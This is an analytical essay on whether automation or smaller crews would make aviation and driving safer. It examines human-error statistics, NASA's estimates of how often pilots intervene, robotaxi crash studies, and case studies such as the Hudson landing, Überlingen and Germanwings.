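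The experiments were too small to measure a difference in accident risk and used existing cockpits, so they do not prove that eMCO is more dangerous. Manufacturers said the eMCO aircraft they want to build would monitor the pilot, but did not give the researchers enough detail to judge how well the new systems would work.

The burden of proof still falls on the manufacturers, since a regulator can refuse a proposal without showing that it is dangerous. The manufacturers may have protected commercial secrets by withholding details of the systems that would replace the second pilot, but this left their central safety claim untested.

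EASA wants further research and better cockpit technology before it considers eMCO again. The "Smart Cockpit" it envisions would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and performance, and protect against security threats. Airlines would first use these systems with two pilots on board.

That order makes sense even for supporters of smaller crews. With two pilots present, an airline could record how often a monitor raises false alarms and whether it detects drowsiness in one pilot before the other pilot does, and a missed warning would be much less likely to cause an accident. If the systems worked, they would also make two-pilot flying safer, so a smaller crew would have to meet a higher standard.

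EASA said the result matched its expectations, but Dubois, writing in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* column, called the report a change of heart. EASA has not ruled out smaller crews in the longer term, but its plans now put improvements to two-pilot cockpits first.

Pilots' unions, whose members' jobs are at stake, want to keep two pilots on every flight whatever the technology. Their main safety objections do not depend on that interest, because EASA's researchers raised similar ones. Simons and Maher (2025) also object on medical grounds that incapacitation sensors are missing or unreliable, and that a lone pilot may urgently need the toilet. They add that data from today's long flights, where extra crew allow pilots to take turns resting, cannot predict how alert a pilot would stay alone in the cockpit. Simons worked on the EASA study, so the article and the study are not fully independent.

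## If human error causes most accidents, would removing people prevent them?

The proposals for smaller airline crews would keep at least one pilot on board, but Uber wanted air taxis to fly without one. Uber wrote in 2016 that operators would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible" to reach "the safest possible operational state".

Uber expected pilots to fly the first air taxis while operators collected proof that automation was safer. It based its case for automation on pilot error. It said that about half of the deaths on US commuter and charter flights occurred in Alaska, where pilots flew into terrain, hit other aircraft or lost control. But it also said that fairly simple automation could prevent these accidents by assisting the pilot. That supports giving pilots better equipment, but it does not show that an aircraft would be safer without them.

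People who make the broader argument usually cite one of two statistics, that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents or that drivers are responsible for 94 percent of US car crashes. Both come from real studies, but neither study tried to measure what would happen if people were removed.

### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, wrote that 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents could be attributed "at least in part" to human error. They cited their own earlier study of US Navy accidents for that range.

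Other military figures are similar. *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists human error as a contributing factor in 73 percent of serious military flight accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps*, found it in over 75 percent of the Navy's most serious jet and helicopter accidents between 1990 and 1996. But the aircrew were involved in only 70 percent of those human-error accidents, or just over half of all the accidents. Mechanics, supervisors and others on the ground make mistakes too, and an aircraft without a pilot would still depend on them.

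A high percentage of accidents from human error also doesn't mean that people are getting worse at flying. Shappell and Wiegmann's *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92* found that accidents from human error declined over 16 years, but much more slowly than accidents from mechanical or environmental causes. Suppose a fleet has 50 accidents of each kind, and later has 30 from human error and 10 from other causes. The human share rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though human error causes 40 percent fewer accidents than before.

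Shappell and Wiegmann warned against the way people use their number. They called it overly simplistic, "if not naive", to write accidents off as pilot error. They preferred the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason, which has four layers:

1. The organization may cut training or flying time to save money.
2. A supervisor may send two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night.
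3. The pilots may be tired or communicate poorly.
4. One of them makes the mistake that leads directly to the accident.

Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Replacing the pilots with automation removes the human weaknesses in the last two layers, but leaves the organization and its managers in place.

The human error category is a poor guide to automation's role in accidents. The Lion Air Flight 610 crash, for example, counts as an accident involving human error because the crew's difficulties contributed to it, even though MCAS, an automated system, pushed the nose down.

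### Where the 94 percent comes from

The figure for cars comes from a survey that Congress ordered. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers went to the scenes of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) covers 5,470 of these crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide.

For each crash, the researchers chose a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash hard to avoid. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases. The vehicle, the environment and unknown reasons accounted for about 2 percent each. Of the driver-related reasons, 41 percent were failures to notice something, often because of distraction. Another 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast, and 11 percent were poor control of the car. Most of the rest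 were cases of drivers falling asleep or errors the researchers could not classify.

The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn tires brakes too late at a badly lit junction on a wet night, only the late braking is likely to be counted. NHTSA warned in the same fact sheet, as Streetsblog USA (2020) points out, that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. Streetsblog complained that organizations, starting with the US Transportation Secretary, went on citing human error as the cause. NHTSA itself dropped the distinction between critical reason and cause when it argued for automated cars.

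Similar figures are much older than this survey. Stanford CIS (2013), a law school center that studies technology, traced several of them. A British study from 1980 gave driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main factors in 95 percent of crashes. An American study from 2001 found that a driver's behavior had "caused or contributed to" 99 percent. The studies count different things, and the British figure includes pedestrians' mistakes, which replacing drivers would not prevent. Both found that people's behavior matters in nearly all crashes, as expected when people do nearly all the driving.

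### Counting the accidents that people prevent

Aviation safety data leave out the flights on which somebody prevented a crash. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) explains this gap with a story from the Second World War. Analysts planned to add armor to Allied bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armor the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

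The NASA team replied to Uber that calling full autonomy the safest option assumes that pilots make flying less safe. They wrote that unless we know how people contribute to safety, any prediction of how safe autonomous aircraft will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect".

A full accounting needs five quantities:

- *A* is the number of accidents today.
- *h* is the share of them that involve human error.
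- *r* is the part of those human-error accidents that automation would avoid.
- *S* is the number of accidents that people now prevent and automation would not.
- *N* is the number of new accidents that automation would cause.

Removing people would avoid *A* × *h* × *r* accidents and add *S* + *N*. It therefore improves safety only if

*A* × *h* × *r* > *S* + *N*.

The 70 to 80 percent and 94 percent figures are estimates of *h*. Anyone who concludes from them alone that removing people would prevent most accidents is assuming that *r* is close to 1 and that *S* and *N* are close to zero.

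### NASA's calculation

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tried to show how large the missing part might be. He combined Boeing's worldwide jet figures for 2007 to 2016 with the upper end of the human-error range and an estimate that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Departures | 244,000,000 |
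| Accidents | 388 |
| Accidents involving human error (80 percent) | 310 |
| Flights without an accident | 243,999,612 |
| Of those, flights on which pilots managed a malfunction (20 percent) | 48,799,922 |

Dividing the last number by 310 gives about 157,000 successful interventions for every accident involving human error. NASA's team gave airline pilots the same ratio in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) and concluded that "pilots cause safety every day".

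The ratio is also a break-even point. Suppose automation avoided all 310 human-error accidents (*r* = 1) and caused no new kinds of accident (*N* = 0). It would still have to handle the 48.8 million malfunctions, and if it turned more than one in 157,000 of them into an accident, it would cause more accidents than it avoided. If it avoided only half of the human-error accidents, the break-even point would be one accident in 315,000 malfunctions.

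The 310 accidents over the ten years average 31 a year. If airline pilots around the world save more than 31 flights a year, or about one every 12 days, that automation would lose, removing them would make flying more dangerous even on these generous assumptions.

New accidents lower the threshold further. MCAS caused two accidents before regulators grounded the 737 MAX, far fewer than 310, but the MAX had about three fatal crashes per million flights. If every jet had flown with an equally dangerous flaw for those ten years, *N* would have been about 750. Regulators would have stepped in long before that, as they did with the MAX, but one bad design could cancel the whole benefit if enough aircraft shared it.

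### Is 157,000 a fair number?

Holbrook called his calculation a thought experiment, and it does not measure how many accidents pilots prevent. The 20 percent comes from cockpit observers whose data the FAA's working group on automation used in 2013. On 20 percent of normal flights, they recorded a malfunction as a "threat", meaning that the crew had to deal with it. They did not find that each of those flights would otherwise have crashed. The working group wrote that most malfunctions cause no accident or incident, and that spare systems or standard procedures handle most kinds of failure.

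Cleared to Dream, an ALPA website for aspiring pilots, says pilots are the reason malfunctions rarely lead to more than a maintenance report. Many of those malfunctions probably would not have led to anything worse even without a pilot's intervention. If one of several redundant sensors fails and the computers stop using it, the crew may only have to read a message and write it down.

How hard it is to break even depends on how many malfunctions are dangerous. The table is again based on the assumption that automation prevents all 310 human-error accidents and causes no new kinds of accident.

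| Malfunctions that would cause an accident if nobody acted | Number in ten years | How often automation could fail to prevent one and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 48.8 million | 1 in 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 1 in 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 1 in 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | nearly 2 in 3 |

The first row is absurd because it implies that a fifth of all flights would crash without a pilot's intervention. In the last row, even a poor automatic system would do better than today's crews. Nobody knows which of the other rows is closest to the truth, so the calculation cannot settle the argument.

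The ratio also compares different kinds of event. It includes every malfunction that pilots managed, dangerous or not, but only those pilot errors that contributed to an accident. Pilots make many other errors, most of which they or their colleagues correct. It would be fairer to compare the accidents that pilots prevent with the accidents they cause, but the number they prevent is the unknown *S*.

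Pilots' unions have also read too much into the figure. Cleared to Dream states that when pilots intervene, 99.9994 percent of malfunctions do not result in an accident. This percentage comes from counting all 310 human-error accidents as malfunctions that pilots failed to manage. Many of those accidents probably involved no malfunction, so the true percentage could be even higher. But it would only show how often malfunctions end safely with pilots on board, not how many would end in accidents without them.

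The ratio may also be too low because, as the British pilots' union BALPA notes, it covers only malfunctions. The FAA's working group reported that bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent of normal flights, and that crews completed only one flight in ten exactly as they had first entered it in the navigation computer. Pilots also catch mistakes by controllers, mechanics and each other. Automation could handle some of this work, such as following a changed route, but engineers would have to design it to do so.

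### Can anyone measure what people prevent?

NASA's researchers looked for evidence of this work where accident investigators usually don't. In a survey, 92 percent of airport tower controllers said they adapted to events at least once a day. The researchers also cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent fully followed the heights and paths of the published arrival routes. Some of the other crews were probably avoiding storms or following controllers' instructions, but the flight tracks do not show the reasons.

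One of their experiments came closer to counting prevented problems. They used data from 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet while approaching to land. An algorithm identified earlier conditions that tended to lead to the excess speed. The researchers then looked for flights that met those conditions but did not end up too fast. On one, the pilot had selected a different speed in time, and on another, the pilot had slowed the descent.

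This method could eventually give a rough estimate of how often pilots prevent a particular problem. But it would not give *S*, because most flights that are too fast at 1,000 feet land safely, and an automatic system might have made the same correction. Researchers would also have to test the automation in the same situations.

Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, warn that designs meant to protect an aircraft from its pilots can also take away their ability to help. Boeing did this when it stopped the control column from interrupting MCAS.

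Airlines can also add automation without removing people, as they did with terrain warning systems. This reduces *A* × *h* and keeps people on board to prevent other accidents, although it can still create new problems. Each human-error accident that such a system prevents is one fewer that a pilotless aircraft could avoid. So a high share of accidents caused by human error is at least as good an argument for helping pilots as for replacing them.

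### How many car crashes could automation avoid?

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, tried to estimate how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. Its researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby re-examined the crashes behind the 94 percent figure and sorted the drivers' errors by type. They asked what would happen if cars perceived the road perfectly and alcohol, illness and sleepiness never affected their driving, but they otherwise drove like people.

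Such cars would have avoided about a third of the crashes. Failures of perception alone explained 24 percent, and incapacitated drivers another 10 percent. Most of the rest involved wrong predictions about other road users, poor control or bad decisions such as speeding. Automated cars would avoid those crashes only if their designers also made them drive more cautiously than people, even when passengers were in a hurry.

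Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving car companies, replied that the institute had underestimated how many crashes automated cars could prevent, because companies were already programming them to obey speed limits and other traffic laws. The group said the institute's own data showed that automated cars could avoid 72 percent of crashes if those caused by speeding and other violations were counted as avoidable.

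The two sides disagreed about *r* in the formula. If drivers were responsible for 94 percent of crashes, *r* is about 0.36 if automation avoids 34 percent of all crashes and about 0.77 if it avoids 72 percent. The industry had the stronger argument about speeding, because a company can decide how fast its cars drive. But both estimates assumed that the equipment would work perfectly, and neither included crashes that automation would add.

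Waymo then tested its own software on real crashes. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its robotaxis. They replaced one vehicle in each crash with a simulated Waymo car, and in some crashes they replaced each of two vehicles in turn.

| Vehicle that Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
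|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that started the chain of events | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one that had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The simulated Waymo car did not speed or run red lights, which prevented many of the crashes. In the three crashes that did not change, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The results suggest that *r* can be very high on the kinds of road the software was built for.

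But the researchers had started with crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, much as the wartime analysts had started with the bombers that returned. Their test could not reveal situations that people handle easily and the software does not. To estimate *S* and *N*, Waymo would also have had to rerun many ordinary trips on which nothing went wrong. The company was also testing its own product and had to make assumptions about how the other driver would have behaved.

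Robotaxis have since provided better evidence than either study, because they carry passengers without a driver and researchers can count their crashes. Their crash rate reflects every part of the formula: the human errors they avoid, the rescues they fail to make and the new mistakes they introduce. Airliners have no comparable record, because no airline flies them without pilots.

### From drivers to programmers

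Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot who advised NHTSA on safety, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that automation moves human error from driving to writing software. People still decide what the car should recognize, how it should respond and when it is ready for the road.

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of a bus with two sections joined by a flexible middle, because its software had wrongly predicted how the rear section would move. The robotaxi had no driver to blame, but an investigator could reasonably blame the people who wrote and tested the code. The design of MCAS was a similar case.

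If Cummings is right, the share of crashes involving human error could stay close to 100 percent even with no drivers left. That share would not show whether the roads had become safer, because the number of crashes could fall a great deal while people remained responsible for nearly all of them. Her argument is strong evidence that *N* is more than zero, but it does not show that *N* is larger than the number of crashes avoided.

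A driver's lapse of attention affects one car, while a programmer's coding error can affect every car in the fleet whenever the same situation arises. Coding errors are also easier to correct. Cruise updated the software in all 300 of its cars after the bus crash, but no one can correct every distracted driver at once. Whether it is worth replacing drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes depends on how soon a company discovers each coding error and how many people are hurt before then.

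## When have people saved flights, and when have machines?

Nobody has counted the accidents that people prevent, but investigators have reconstructed some rescues almost second by second. Both sides cite these cases, but a rescue by a crew or a machine is evidence against the other only if the other would have done worse.

### Landing on the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured (NTSB, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, 2010).

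The pilots had trained for losing both engines at high altitude, where they would have time to restart one, and for landing on water with one engine running. They had no training or checklist for losing both engines so low, according to *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a US Department of Transportation study (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023). The first officer quickly found the closest matching checklist, but it was too long to finish. Sullenberger had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist.

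Investigators later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

| Simulated attempt | Runs | Landed safely |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, turning at once | 13 | 7 |
| Teterboro, turning at once | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia, turning after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Airbus accepted that a return to LaGuardia was "technically feasible" but said the pilots had decided correctly, according to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010). HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* explains that a return would have left Sullenberger little or no time to assess the situation before turning back. The NTSB allowed 35 seconds for a real crew to understand the failure and choose a plan, and concluded that the river gave the best chance of survival.

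A computer could compare the aircraft's gliding range with the nearby runways almost instantly, instead of needing 35 seconds. Garmin already sells a system for small aircraft, Smart Glide, that does this and steers toward an airport. A similar system might have brought Flight 1549 back to LaGuardia, but nearly half of the immediate turns in the simulator failed, and a real failure could have ended in a crowded neighborhood. The software would also have had to recognize when trying for any runway was too risky and choose the river instead. Its designers would have had to anticipate that situation, which the people who wrote the checklists had not done.

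The A320's envelope protection also helped. Sullenberger was busy looking for a place to land and missed the display showing that he was flying too slowly. Just above the water he pulled the stick all the way back, which could have stalled an aircraft without hard limits. The flight computers kept the wing below its stalling angle, which they could do partly because the auxiliary power unit was supplying electricity.

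FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* explains that the protection also "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose that softens a landing. The aircraft hit the water hard enough to damage the rear fuselage, and water came in. The NTSB traced the damage partly to the low speed on the approach, which had left little room to raise the nose. The crew chose the river and the computers prevented a stall, so both contributed to the rescue. Luck also helped, because the aircraft happened to carry rafts for long flights over water and rescuers were close by.

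### Qantas 32 and its alerts

On November 4, 2010, an engine burst on an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through wiring and a fuel tank in the wing, and systems with no connection to the engine began to fail.

The aircraft could still hold its altitude on three engines, so the crew had time. Their problem was the number of alerts. An A380 displays faults in order of priority, with instructions for each. The crew spent 50 minutes working through the list while new alerts kept arriving and some old ones came back. They tried to verify each instruction and began to doubt some. One was to transfer fuel between tanks, which they agreed not to do. Chandra and colleagues call this the correct choice because of the damage to the tank.

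The captain used basic principles of flight to work out how to fly the damaged aircraft, and tested the controls before the approach. The crew landed an hour and 50 minutes after the engine burst. They could not shut down one engine, so everyone waited on board for another 50 minutes, but nobody was hurt.

An automatic system that followed its own instructions would have transferred the fuel. It would also have lacked the passengers' reports of fuel leaking from the wing, which the crew had. Engineers could add sensors and better rules, and a computer could test the controls itself. But the engineers would have to anticipate damage that cuts the wiring the computer depends on.

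The flight is weaker evidence for a normal two-pilot crew because five pilots were in the cockpit, including one captain assessing the flight's captain and another evaluating that assessor.

### How pilots deal with failures

Chandra and colleagues compared these two flights with Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX crashes. The crews that survived had more experience, and the study concludes that experience helps pilots manage a failure. But the five flights differed in other ways. The surviving crews probably all spoke English as their first language, and two of the three had more time. An engine failure is also easy to recognize, whereas the MAX crews never worked out that a sensor was wrong. The study calls its conclusions "somewhat speculative".

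It also examined 20 confidential pilot reports of malfunctions on other flights. The crews had trouble diagnosing the problem in about half the cases, and in nearly all of them they could not fix it in the air. Most diverted or turned back. These rescues are much less dramatic than a landing on a river, and they depend largely on a pilot deciding when to stop troubleshooting and land. A machine might be able to make that decision, at least when the aircraft still flies normally.

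*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, examined 14 accidents in which a crew prevented a worse outcome. It concluded that airliners will need pilots for the foreseeable future to deal with severe structural damage from a hidden fault, software flaws, problems nobody anticipated, and floods of alerts from interconnected systems.

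Some of the 14 are less simple than that conclusion suggests. In 2001 the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided their Airbus A330 to the Azores, saving all 306 people on board. But they had earlier opened a valve that let fuel from the good side flow to the leaking engine. Software that compared fuel used with fuel remaining could have identified the leak sooner.

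On SAS Flight 751, the pilots saved everyone on board after automation made an emergency worse. In 1991, ice from the wings entered both engines of an MD-81 leaving Stockholm. The pilots reduced power on one engine, but an automatic system increased it again, which helped to destroy the engines. Nobody had told the pilots about the system and, as with MCAS, they did not know it was counteracting them. They landed in a field, and all 129 people survived.

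Crews also fail in emergencies that other crews survive. Sarter and colleagues compared several flights that lost all power, including TransAsia Flight 235 in 2015. One of its two engines stopped producing thrust shortly after takeoff from Taipei, and the captain shut down the other. The crash killed 43 people. A system that checked which engine was working before allowing a shutdown could have saved them.

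### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force has the best record of automatic rescues. Flying into the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot had become disoriented or passed out in a tight turn. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting the fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). By the early 2020s it credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and a similar number of aircraft.

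Auto GCAS works by waiting as long as it safely can:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on a terrain map, as an airliner's terrain warning system does.
2. It keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g.
3. As long as that path clears the ground with a small margin, the system does nothing.
4. When the margin is about to disappear, it performs the maneuver, then returns control to the pilot.

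A pilot who had noticed the danger would normally have pulled up before the system activated, so if it does activate, the pilot has very probably not noticed. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to react, so it produces more false alarms. The designers put avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived toward the ground faster than sound. His instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout at him over the radio to recover, and no warning could have helped while he was unconscious. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

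An airliner would be harder to protect this way. At the same speed, a pull-up at 2.5 g follows a curve about 2.7 times as wide as one at 5 g, so the system would have to act much earlier, when a dangerous descent is harder to distinguish from an ordinary approach near high ground. False GPS signals could also make it pull up when there was no mountain ahead.

### The first emergency automatic landing

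Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land some small aircraft without a pilot's help. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated because of the low pressure. According to the operator, both pilots were fit to fly but decided to let the system continue. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

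The flight proved that the system can work outside a test, but it probably did not save anyone, because two conscious pilots in a controllable aircraft could almost certainly have landed. The 2005 crash of Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737 without the system, is a better argument for it. The cabin failed to pressurize after the aircraft left Cyprus, and both pilots misunderstood the warnings and lost consciousness. The autopilot kept flying until the fuel ran out near Athens, and all 121 people on board died.

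The second pilot on the Helios flight was no protection because the same thin air disabled both pilots. An automatic landing system would have had a good chance of landing the aircraft safely, since it was otherwise working and had plenty of fuel when the pilots passed out. Landing such an aircraft takes many minutes, but engineers can specify the task in advance. Specifying how to land the damaged A380 would be much harder.

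### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen on July 1, 2002, is the clearest case of people overruling a machine that was right. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near the Swiss-German border. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and part of his conflict-warning system was off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but the line was down.

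The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his own and the crew kept descending. The DHL crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

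If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the crew had reason to trust the controller, because their manual described his instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions. German investigators criticized the rules on TCAS as incomplete and contradictory, and regulators later made clear that pilots must follow it even when a controller instructs otherwise.

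The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS. That crew's captain saw the other jet and avoided it with a dive that hurt about 100 people. But pilots cannot rely on seeing another aircraft in time, especially at night.

An autopilot that followed TCAS commands, as some now do, would have prevented the Überlingen collision. It would also make a faulty command more dangerous, so it makes sense only if TCAS is right much more often than the crews who overrule it.

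### When a pilot is the danger

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in, because a pilot inside can block the emergency access code. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines had strengthened cockpit doors and added that feature to keep hijackers out. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

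The automation followed the co-pilot's commands. Envelope protection did not intervene, because a steady descent is within an airliner's limits. An automatic pull-up like the F-16's could have saved the flight, but only if the co-pilot could not turn it off. But then pilots also could not overrule it when its data were wrong.

A second person in the cockpit could have opened the door. European regulators at first recommended that airlines always keep two people there, but later let each airline decide. The co-pilot needed only about ten minutes alone, and under the eMCO proposals one pilot could be alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours.

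On September 30, 2026, people on board stopped another attack, this time on flydubai Flight 1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 carrying 174 people from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The plane fell more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds, according to Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026).

Early reports described a stabbing. *flydubai incident* (Pavithran, 2026) summarizes the fuller account that prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates gave on October 9. The prosecutors allege that the co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. A pilot due to fly the return journey noticed the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing, used the access code to enter, and saw the attack. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot. The two return-flight pilots regained control and landed at Tabuk, in Saudi Arabia.

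The prosecutors say the co-pilot confessed to planning to crash into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. *flydubai incident probe* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that his recruitment checks had shown no warning signs. The criminal investigation continues, and Saudi Arabia has opened a separate safety investigation, according to *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* (Lampert, Hepher and colleagues, 2026).

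Some details remain uncertain. Passengers say in the Associated Press' *Why a co-pilot attacked the captain of an Israel-bound flight remains unknown* (2026) that the wounded captain opened the door to let them in, but prosecutors say the other pilot's access code opened it. One passenger said that, before the pilots took over, he steadied the aircraft using what he had learned from a television program about air crashes.

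Two extra pilots happened to be on board, so the rescue does not show that two pilots are enough. With only the usual crew, the flight would have depended on a badly injured captain and the passengers. An automatic landing system that cabin crew could activate might have helped. But anyone who could activate it, including a hijacker, could use it to take control from a healthy pilot.

Taking pilots off the aircraft would remove the risk that one crashes it deliberately, but it would add the risk that an attacker gains access through its software or radio link. IATA left the Germanwings crash out of its 2015 accident figures because it was deliberate, so the published rates make human pilots look slightly safer than they are.

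### Air India 171

The evidence on Air India Flight 171 supports neither side. India's preliminary report, published a month after the June 2025 crash, found that both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, about three seconds after takeoff. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not.

The switches returned to "run" 10 and 14 seconds after they moved. The engines' computers automatically began to restart them, but the Boeing 787 was too low. The report did not establish who or what moved the switches, or why, so it does not support calling the crash a mistake, a deliberate act or a technical failure.

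Software could stop the cutoff switches from shutting down both engines just after takeoff. But pilots also use those switches when an engine is on fire, and both engines can catch fire, though this is very rare. A designer would have to decide which danger matters more, and this report doesn't establish what happened on Flight 171.

### Fast threats and unforeseen ones

The machines in these cases did best against fast, well-defined threats. Auto GCAS, TCAS and envelope protection each monitor for one danger, have the data needed to detect it, and respond in much the same way every time. They can act within seconds, even if a pilot is unconscious or looking elsewhere. Autoland's task takes longer, but engineers can describe it in advance too.

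People did best when several things went wrong in a combination nobody had planned for. The Qantas 32 crew had to decide which of the aircraft's own instructions to ignore, and Sullenberger, on Flight 1549, had to choose between a runway and a river. Flight 1549 also involved a task better suited to a machine, because a computer could have calculated the glide faster, but the crew still had to consider an option outside the procedures.

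This pattern is plausible, but famous cases are not a representative sample. A river landing makes headlines, while a pilot who turns back with a faulty gauge may leave only a confidential report. Most collisions that TCAS prevents also get little attention. The FAA picked the five accidents that Chandra and colleagues reviewed, and Sarter and colleagues chose their cases because the crews had prevented something worse, so neither set can show how often crews succeed.

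Choosing cases by their outcome can reverse the answer to whether crews or machines save more flights. Suppose crews face 100 similar emergencies and save 60 flights, and we could rerun each emergency with a machine in charge.

| | Flights the crew saved | Flights the crew lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The machine would save | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The last column shows that the machine would save more flights overall, because it would have saved 30 that people lost and lost 20 that people saved. Studying only the crews' successes or only the crashes would give one of these numbers correctly, but both are needed to tell whether crews or the machine would save more flights. With different numbers, it could be the crews.

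## Are cars safer when a driver supervises the automation?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), like the fighter system that pulls up by itself, monitors for one danger and acts only when a crash is close. Partial automation steers and controls speed for miles at a time while the driver watches the road. Many new cars have both, so a low crash rate among cars with partial automation may be due entirely to AEB.

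### How much emergency braking helps

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision looks likely, the system warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake hard enough.

The largest study of how driver assistance affects injuries is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It comes from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and automakers that the nonprofit MITRE runs. The researchers checked 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 against police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had been in a crash.

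The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they estimated exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the car's own AEB should not affect. Suppose cars without AEB hit another vehicle 1,000 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times, a ratio of 1. If cars with AEB hit another vehicle 255 times and were hit from behind 500 times, their ratio is 0.51, so AEB has cut crashes in which the car hits another vehicle by 49 percent. They also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

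| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting a vehicle from behind | 49.1 percent fewer | 55.3 percent fewer | 41.8 percent fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5 percent fewer (injury crashes only) | 7.9 percent fewer | 10.0 percent fewer (could be chance) |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping, leaving the road | 5.3 percent fewer | 9.2 percent fewer | not given |
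| The same plus lane centering | 4.4 percent fewer | 10.6 percent fewer | not given |

AEB has also improved, reducing rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent in the oldest model years and 51.6 percent in the newest. But only about 1 percent of the rear-end crashes in the study killed or seriously injured anyone, so halving them would reduce road deaths by far less than half.

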